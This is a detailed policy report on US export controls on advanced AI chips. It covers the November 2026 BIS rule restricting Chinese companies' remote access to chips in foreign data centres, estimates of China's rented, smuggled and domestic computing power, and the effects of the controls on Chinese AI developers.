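Some companies have flown their data to servers abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. A hundred terabytes of video and images would take about nine days to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line, while a flight takes a few hours. The trained model is easier to bring back, because a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each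 takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on one drive.

The current restrictions apply to the use of the chips, not to models trained on them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some advanced models' parameters, but BIS rescinded it.

### Why renting was lawful

BIS, which enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), had told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export: "[t]he service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". Its reasoning, as WilmerHale quotes it, was that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Whether a licence was needed therefore depended on the shipment of chips to the data centre, and shipments to a Malaysian-owned centre in Malaysia usually didn't need one.

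The headquarters test restricted Chinese companies that wanted to buy chips for their own foreign data centres. Some exporters wondered whether the test had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved part of the test to another section of the regulations. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that the test had applied continuously since November 2023. Alibaba would therefore have needed a licence to put H100s in its own data centre in Johor, but not to rent them there from a Malaysian company.

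Renting had some limits before the new rule. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned suppliers that training AI models in data centres for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also said it might add a foreign company to the Entity List if the company's training could support those uses. A supplier could resolve the red flag by establishing that the customer was training a model for a harmless use, such as a parking assistant.

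BIS now also argues that some large leases needed a licence all along. The 2023 headquarters test covers chips sent abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In the introduction to the November 2026 rule, BIS writes that "for" includes shipments made on a Chinese company's behalf. For example, the company may have bought the chips directly or indirectly, or been the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the licence requirement to report themselves.

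This can be reconciled with the earlier cloud advice, which concerns the rental of the chips after they are shipped, not the shipment itself. But an exporter could hardly have inferred a 50% threshold from the word "for". Holland & Knight puts "clarification" in quotation marks and calls it expansive. The reading matters most for arrangements like the one reported in Johor, where the user's own group helped to pay.

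### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered changing the statute. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 and told the House that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. His bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the bill as closing a perceived gap in the agency's powers.

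Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. BIS had called for the bill to pass. The Senate still had not passed it when BIS issued the new rule ten months later. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so if the Senate doesn't pass this one before early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control.

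### Section 744.24, step by step

The November 2026 rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", largely restricts such access without a new statute. Its central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. BIS says in its summary that the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. This applies to data centres in any foreign country, including those run by American companies. Servers are covered even if the chips make up only a small share of their value, because the rule removes the usual allowance for minor US content.

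The section also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre lawfully imported its chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs its own licence even if the chips have not moved or changed hands. Whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it must get that licence, even if they had no part in importing it. Sellers who ship without a licence must now tell the recipient about this requirement in advance, according to The National Law Review (2026).

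**The threshold.** A licence is necessary once the data centre provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to Chinese companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips concerned. An H100 scores 15,840, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

so 757 H100s are under the line and the 758th crosses it. In servers of eight chips each, that is 94 servers. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks score about 2.9 million TPP each, so four are under the line and a fifth is over it.

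At full rated speed, 757 H100s would train the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section's example in about 97 days, or in about eight months at 40% of that speed. That much computing power is enough for many industrial and academic models but far too little for a company that hopes to match the largest American ones. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

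**Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources and work as one. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting one customer's chips between two connected buildings.

**Indirect customers.** BIS says the section also applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a customer from outside China is training AI models for a Chinese company, taking part in such training or "providing" models to one. A Singapore software firm that rents chips to run a translation model and sells the service to a Chinese airline could count as "providing" a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may have to rewrite their contracts to find out what their customers' customers are doing.

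A supplier must obtain and keep information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. This is hard on colocation operators, who may be unable to answer because they see only a customer's locked server cage and electricity use.

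A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the operator must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it, so meeting the deadline depends on how quickly BIS works. The National Law Review reports that BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of refusal for most direct sales of the best chips to China.

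The licence requirement doesn't apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system", if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports the arrangement to BIS. The system's only purpose must be to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Software that writes an online shop's product descriptions doesn't qualify, because the definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

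The exception may matter a good deal in Malaysia, where data centres also host social-media and e-commerce applications, people in the industry told The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). It does not help a hospital that reads scans or an institute that forecasts floods. It also creates an incentive to misdescribe the work, because the same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a chatbot overnight. An outsider would need the tenant's software or usage records to tell which they were doing.

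### An example from Johor

Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor lawfully imported 2,000 H100s in 2025. It rents 1,200 to a Chinese car maker training driver-assistance software, 300 to a Singapore firm that supplies a language model to a Chinese airline, and the remaining 500 to Malaysian universities.

The car maker's share is 1,200 × 15,840, or about 19 million TPP. That is well over the threshold, so the operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep the tenant on the same terms. The software's civilian purpose doesn't exempt the operator, though they can mention it in the application.

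The operator's supplier may also have broken the rules. On BIS's reading of the older headquarters test, the car maker is the data centre's primary remote user because it uses 60% of the chips. If the supplier shipped the chips expecting the car maker to use them, BIS would say the supplier needed a licence in 2025 and should report itself now.

The operator could try to reduce the car maker's share or change what the chips do. The table shows how section 744.24 would apply in several possible cases.

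| Arrangement | TPP provided to Chinese companies | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Car maker keeps 1,200 chips | 19.0 million | Yes |
| Car maker cut to 700 chips, Singapore firm leaves | 11.1 million | No |
| Car maker cut to 700, Singapore firm keeps 300 | 11.1 million, or 15.8 million if BIS adds the two | Unclear |
| Car maker has 700 chips in Johor and 500 at a linked site in Indonesia | 19.0 million | Yes |
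| Car maker has 700 chips in Johor and 500 with an unconnected operator | 11.1 million and 7.9 million | Apparently not |
| A Chinese online shop takes all 1,200, only to recommend products | 19.0 million | No, after a report to BIS |

If the operator wants another 500 H100s, the supplier will need a licence in any case, because the same rule added Malaysia to the destination test. The supplier will also ask who the tenants are and who owns them. An operator that had promised its tenants confidentiality would have to break that promise or lose the order.

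### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service, and WilmerHale sees "a lack of clarity" about whether the Act supports every part of the new rule. It notes that BIS had advised companies that its regulations did not cover this service, and then asked Congress for a law to cover it.

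BIS wrote the section so that the licence requirement applies to the chips and depends on what the exporter knows about their use. BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods, and it describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. The comparison is persuasive for new shipments. If BIS can block a shipment of chips to a weapons laboratory, it can presumably block one to a data centre that will serve a company it considers dangerous.

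The argument is much weaker for chips that are already in place. If a Malaysian company owns its servers, keeps them where they are and signs a new customer, it has transferred nothing in the ordinary sense. To call this a "transfer", BIS has to treat the change of customer as a change in the use of the chips. The two changes are similar in a data centre, where chips are used only to compute for customers, but the same reasoning would let BIS regulate almost any service performed with an American machine.

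The unpassed bill does limited damage to BIS's legal position, because agencies often ask for explicit powers they believe they already hold, and American courts tend to give little weight to bills that Congress didn't enact. Companies would also find it difficult to challenge BIS directly, because the 2018 Act exempts it from most of the general law that companies use to sue agencies. BIS's authority is most likely to be tested if it penalises an operator and the operator contests the charge.

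Most foreign operators will probably comply before any court rules, because data centres need to keep buying chips and those that continue without a licence risk "future export restrictions" under the rule. An operator in Johor that doubts BIS's legal authority over its existing servers still depends on BIS for its next ones. This risk matters less to an operator that has all the American chips it wants or can buy Chinese ones.

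The rule was also drafted in an unusual way. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments and suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. This doesn't make the rule invalid, but the officials who must interpret it did not draft it.

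### Vague terms and gaps

The rule doesn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that the term covers anything above 12 million TPP, but an operator just under that figure can't be sure the February deadline doesn't apply to it. WilmerHale add that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift.

The rule is also unclear about whether to add up the computing power used by separate Chinese customers. If a cloud provider had ten Chinese customers using 700 H100s each in one data centre, they would use 7,000 between them, or about 111 million TPP. The data centre would be at nine times the threshold if BIS counted the customers together, but would need no licence if BIS counted them one by one.

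BIS could settle such points after the comment period closes on 19 January 2027, but it would then have only 29 days before existing services need their licences. In late November, Malaysia's trade ministry was still seeking clarification from Washington and had not sent the country's data centres an official notice. YTL has said the rule doesn't affect its colocation services, but this may be wrong, because the section covers whoever has possession of the hardware and the servers are in YTL's building.

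As the rule is worded, a Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them crossing the threshold. This would work well for inference, where each site can serve its own users. Training one large model across separate sites is harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites well enough to do that might make them "linked".

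Section 744.24 appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to hardware sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Texas gets the same computing power as it would from the same chip in Johor. Other rules, such as those on military uses, could still apply, and American officials can inspect a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Malaysia. But if the danger lies in the models that Chinese companies train, the location of the chips makes little difference. The Remote Access Security Act would be a more natural way to close this gap, because it deals with access by foreigners rather than shipments.

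Enforcement will need different evidence from smuggling cases, because confirming a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The useful records are contracts, payments and logs of who connected and when, and most of these belong to foreign companies. A Chinese tenant could also rent through a front company, just as smugglers used false end users to obtain hardware. According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List.

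### Since the Trump–Xi meeting

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had already called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", and its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the two leaders promised greater cooperation on AI.

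The meeting brought no announced change to the rule, and Holland & Knight's account of 1 December still gives the original terms. The US government instead added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 24 November, including Speedmatrix and the Alibaba subsidiary that had financed it. Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise data centres not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them services. The 12 million TPP threshold no longer matters much for these seven companies, because the listing restricts supplies to them whatever the quantity.

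Trump has also talked about restricting data centres that American companies operate abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote on 27 November that it was unclear what policy, if any, would follow.

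## How much computing power does China get by each route?

In 2026 Chinese companies were renting chips abroad with the computing power of about one million H100s. Smugglers had probably brought about two thirds as much into China by the end of 2025. Nobody has a full count, so both figures are estimates from court papers, press reports and data-centre records. The chips that China makes or imports legally probably add up to more than either figure, though many of them are weaker.

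### One unit for different chips

Analysts compare the routes by converting every chip into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, and so does *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. Epoch's figures for individual smuggling cases suggest that a B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100s, or about 17 H20s.

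The unit doesn't account for memory, so it understates the value of the H20, which can generate responses for a single user faster than an H100. It also doesn't reflect whether the chips are close enough together to train a large model. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that to make up for weaker chips, Chinese companies would have to concentrate their computing power more than any American laboratory does, which is difficult when they compete with each other.

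### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the total in two ways, from the chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale inside China. It ran many simulations, each using randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs.

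For the first approach, Epoch listed the public allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from the Super Micro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap in the records. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch then reduced the total for false or overstated allegations and raised it for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of all diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%.

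A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. If three quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and everything in the smaller cases reached China, the total would be about 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after a 20% reduction for inaccurate reporting. The true total would then be about 1.5 million if investigators have found 10% of the smuggling, 610,000 if they have found 25%, and 190,000 if they have found 80%. Epoch's full model gives a median of 530,000 for this approach.

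Epoch based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender reveals the earlier shipments too. That is reasonable, but we can't infer much from it about smugglers who have never been caught.

The second approach multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, but the range is wider, from 230,000 to 2.3 million, because both the number of sellers and their sales are uncertain.

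Two other groups have published estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. This implied roughly 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. The table uses the figures from Epoch's comparison of the three estimates.

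| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch modelled its count of sellers on the CNAS method, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three. Epoch's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

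### What trade data can show

Customs records provide a way to look for diversion that doesn't depend on someone getting caught. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia rose by 366% in the year to March 2025, but the customs code covers laptops as well as AI servers. Even if every item was an AI server, the rise wouldn't show diversion, because Malaysia was building data centres that needed servers. Some of the servers may have stayed in Johor for Chinese tenants, and those would count as rented computing.

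In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* series reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap. Smugglers have good reason to hide the servers from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, since selling US-restricted chips isn't illegal in China.

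$3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price of the Super Micro servers ($2.5 billion for 141,000). That is a little over a quarter of Epoch's median for all smuggling, a plausible share for one country on the route. However, the gap could have causes other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips. The comparison also misses any server that entered China through another country or under a false description.

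### Rented chips

The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that Chinese companies would use 794.2 megawatts of AI computing capacity abroad by the end of 2026, with 505.8 megawatts (64%) of it in South-east Asia. The investment bank Natixis, also citing IFP, puts the South-east Asian share at about two thirds in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Lebanon24, relaying an article in *The Diplomat*, overstates it as about three quarters.

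Converting megawatts into chips requires a figure for the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the cooling. xAI's Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, offers a real example. It had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. On that basis,

794,200 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 529,000 H100s

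and the South-east Asian part would be about 337,000.

This estimate is probably too low, because newer chips do more work per watt. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000. If the rest of the data centre's power use grows in proportion, each B200 needs about 2.14 kilowatts, so 794.2 megawatts would run about 371,000 of them. If each B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, that is about 930,000 H100-equivalents. IFP puts rented computing in 2026 at one million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report relaying the *South China Morning Post*. The two IFP figures are therefore compatible if most of the rented chips are Blackwells, such as the B200.

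*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ChinaTalk's newer model, published after the November 2026 rule, gives a slightly higher figure. It estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents usable for frontier work. That is about a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Rented chips are a smaller share of China's total computing power, about a fifth, because so many of its other chips are in smaller clusters.

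In April ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third of a total of 2.7 million. A third of that is about 900,000, so the estimated rented amount had risen by November, when it was 1.2 million. The share fell because ChinaTalk's estimate of the total grew faster, to about six million if 1.2 million is a fifth of it. Some of that growth is real, but some comes from the change of model.

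Records of individual data centres support a figure of this size. Using Epoch's data, ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the computing power abroad that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. This share is much higher than IFP's 64% for all of South-east Asia, perhaps because a few very large buildings are easier to track than chips scattered across many clouds.

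The estimate is uncertain because data centres rarely name their tenants. Natixis estimated that 32% of the operating data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. These percentages cover data centres of all kinds, including many with no AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, forecast that the big Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing abroad to nearly four gigawatts by 2029. This implies that they already leased nearly two gigawatts, more than twice IFP's figure for AI alone.

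*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese customers rent between 670,000 and about nine million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is based on the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power leaves about 16 million, and removing the chips set aside for the leading American AI laboratories leaves about nine million. Chinese customers share those nine million with every other customer in the world, so the true figure is almost certainly far below the upper limit.

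All these estimates predate any effect of the November rule. IFP had expected rented computing to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. How much will remain depends partly on the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest of the three Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably TikTok's parent, ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, Chinese companies could keep using much of the capacity. In ChinaTalk's model, every extra 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months.

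### Legal imports and Chinese chips

China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Epoch counts these as equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, which implies nearly 1.5 million H20s.

Licensed sales of newer chips have so far added little to China's computing power. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* mentions US approval for nearly 900,000 AI chips, but China has in effect blocked imports of the H200, the main chip the United States is willing to license. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that many are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. If 900,000 H200s arrived, they would add almost as much computing power as China rents. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-east Asia, according to ChinaTalk,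 but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

China's own output is small compared with American production. A Hudson Institute analysis by David Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. That is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, at about 2.5 H100s per B300. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's, mainly because of the limited supply of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's chips may also do less useful work than their rated speed implies. Goldman Sachs estimated that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C chips generate between a sixth and a third as much text a day as Nvidia's H800, according to World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*.

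Nobody has separated China's stock of domestically made chips from its stock of legal imports with much precision. Epoch's comparisons imply that the two together came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For late 2026, IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's 4.6 million to renting and another fifth to smuggling, which leaves about 2.6 million. Huawei's 2026 output would account for less than a third of the difference between these estimates. Other Chinese chipmakers could account for some of the rest, but Epoch and IFP probably also count older and weaker chips differently.

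### The routes side by side

| Route | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, total through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Low to moderate: the detection rate is a guess |
| Rented abroad, 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 million | 530,000 if all the chips were H100s; 9 million is the most Chinese customers could have rented | Moderate for the rough size, low for who the tenants are |
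| Legal imports: H20s up to April 2025 | 220,000 | Up to 900,000 more if all the approved chips were H200s and arrived | Fairly high for the H20s, low for later deliveries |
| Domestic: Huawei's output in 2026 | No single figure | 155,000 to 400,000 | Low to moderate: excludes other makers and earlier chips |
| China's total, 2026 | 4.6 million | About 2.7 million (April) to 6 million (November) in ChinaTalk's models | Low |
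| US total, end of 2026 | About 28 million | No published range | Low: rough arithmetic |

The rows don't add up to China's total, because they cover different periods and leave out older legal imports and most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's April total, based on counting chips, was 2.7 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* tried to check that total by estimating how much computing power China's AI companies need. It arrived at about 2.8 million, but by its own account it relies on a good deal of guesswork. The result depends heavily on how busy the chips are assumed to be, because China needs more chips to do the same work if they are idle more often.

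About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide through 2025. IFP expects American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, or about 17 million H100s, which would bring the total to about 37 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance in its sample of large clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. If the United States has 75% of the 37 million, it would have about 28 million, or about six times as much computing power as China. IFP's estimate for AI training is much higher, at about sixteen to one.

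China probably got more computing power in 2026 from renting in third countries than from smuggling through them, but the gap is small enough that the order could be wrong. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling only runs through the end of 2025. Another 340,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would bring the smuggled total to one million, matching IFP's figure for renting, and Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 in 2025 alone. IFP puts the two routes only a few percentage points apart.

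Renting looks more important when the measure is the ability to train a frontier model. Rented chips are often new and sit together in large data centres, while many Chinese resellers handle orders of only a few hundred chips. Smugglers have also supplied some large clusters in China, including some with Blackwells, but people in the industry told reporters that these fall far short of what Chinese companies need for training. Smuggled chips are harder to take back, though. An operator in Johor can end a lease in February 2027, but a server already in Shanghai will keep working for years.

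## What have the controls done to civilian AI work in China?

A shortage of computing power has slowed the training of China's largest AI models and, at times, made Chinese AI services slow or expensive. It has had much less effect on the many companies that build products on models developed by others. There is very little direct evidence about its effect on universities and hospitals.

US export controls are only one cause of the shortage. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, blamed the controls, weaker Chinese chips and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China's AI capabilities* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that leading Chinese firms would spend just over $70 billion on data centres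 and chips in 2026, against about $490 billion in the United States. This seven-to-one ratio is close to the six-to-one gap in total computing power.

The Chinese government has also added to the shortage. ZDNet Korea, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in November 2025 that ByteDance had obtained more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company, but that regulators had barred it from using them in new data centres.

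### Frontier developers

The companies that train China's most capable models need thousands of advanced chips working together for months. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training capacity and prefers providers abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who told Reuters that the company expects this six-month interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The person also said that data centres in China could not make up the shortfall.

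This worst case comes from an unnamed source, but Moonshot already seems to be preparing for it. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and is trying to rent computing power in Europe, where section 744.24 also applies. It plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training models on their processors.

The delay at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is harder to attribute. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but had not done so by late that month. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one. The remote-access rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the original delay, though the source said the rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai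 has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

Measures against distillation and limits on rented computing affect different stages of model development. Pretraining gives a model its general abilities and uses huge amounts of text and computing power. Post-training then refines how the model handles particular tasks, often with examples of good answers. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that measures against distillation mainly slow the smaller updates between flagship models, while limits on rented computing hold back the large pretraining runs that flagships need.

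Not every developer depends on chips abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more than other developers, which combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. ZDNet Korea reported in 2025 that DeepSeek trained its models inside China on a large stock of Nvidia chips bought before the restrictions. A rule on foreign data centres would therefore do DeepSeek less immediate harm, but its chips are ageing.

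### Slow answers and higher prices

Users notice a chip shortage most directly when a company can't run enough copies of a good model it has trained. In the summer of 2025, after the United States had restricted the H20, Chinese AI services had slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A few days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot posted, "We’ve heard your feedback—Kimi K2 is SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW." DeepSeek reportedly held back a model to avoid the same problem.

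DeepSeek rationed its next flagship, V4, by price. When it launched the model in 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan, which relayed Reuters. Pro uses 49 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word) and Flash uses 13 billion, so Pro needs roughly 3.8 times as much computation. The price ratio was therefore up to about three times what the extra computation alone would justify. Pro also takes up more memory, and companies often charge extra for their best product, so the shortage may not explain the whole gap.

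A month after the launch, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on Pro permanent, which cut the maximum price from 24 yuan to 6 yuan (about $0.83) per million word-pieces. DeepSeek had earlier predicted that the price would fall sharply once Huawei's new systems became widely available in the second half of the year, but it did not confirm that better supply had made the discount possible.

Weaker chips also make people wait longer for the first word of an answer. Before replying, a model has to process the whole prompt, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each word-piece. If a hospital administrator gives V4-Pro a report of 100,000 word-pieces, that comes to

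2 × 49 billion × 100,000 ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁵ operations

or about 66 seconds on one H20 at its full 16-bit speed, compared with 10 seconds on an H100. Operators divide the work among many chips, which shortens both times but doesn't change the ratio.

Engineers can recover some of the difference. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how a group that develops software for running language models had to adapt V4-Pro to H20s, which remain in wide use but lack the circuits for 4-bit arithmetic found in newer Nvidia chips. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model fills about 800 GB, so an operator needs at least nine 96 GB H20s to hold it. A hospital with one eight-chip server would have to use a smaller model or send its work to somebody else's data centre.

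DeepSeek could reach far more people with more chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI. IAPS presents this as a danger of selling the chips, but the estimate also shows how much ordinary use a shortage can prevent.

### Large internet companies

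China's internet giants have more money and more chips than the start-ups, and they can choose which of their businesses face a shortage. In 2025 Tencent kept AI chips for its own products rather than renting them to customers, and said the shortage was limiting its cloud growth. By the September quarter of 2026 it was providing more chip capacity to customers. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reports that its chief executive, Pony Ma, attributed faster cloud growth partly to this change. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that cloud revenue rose 35% in a year.

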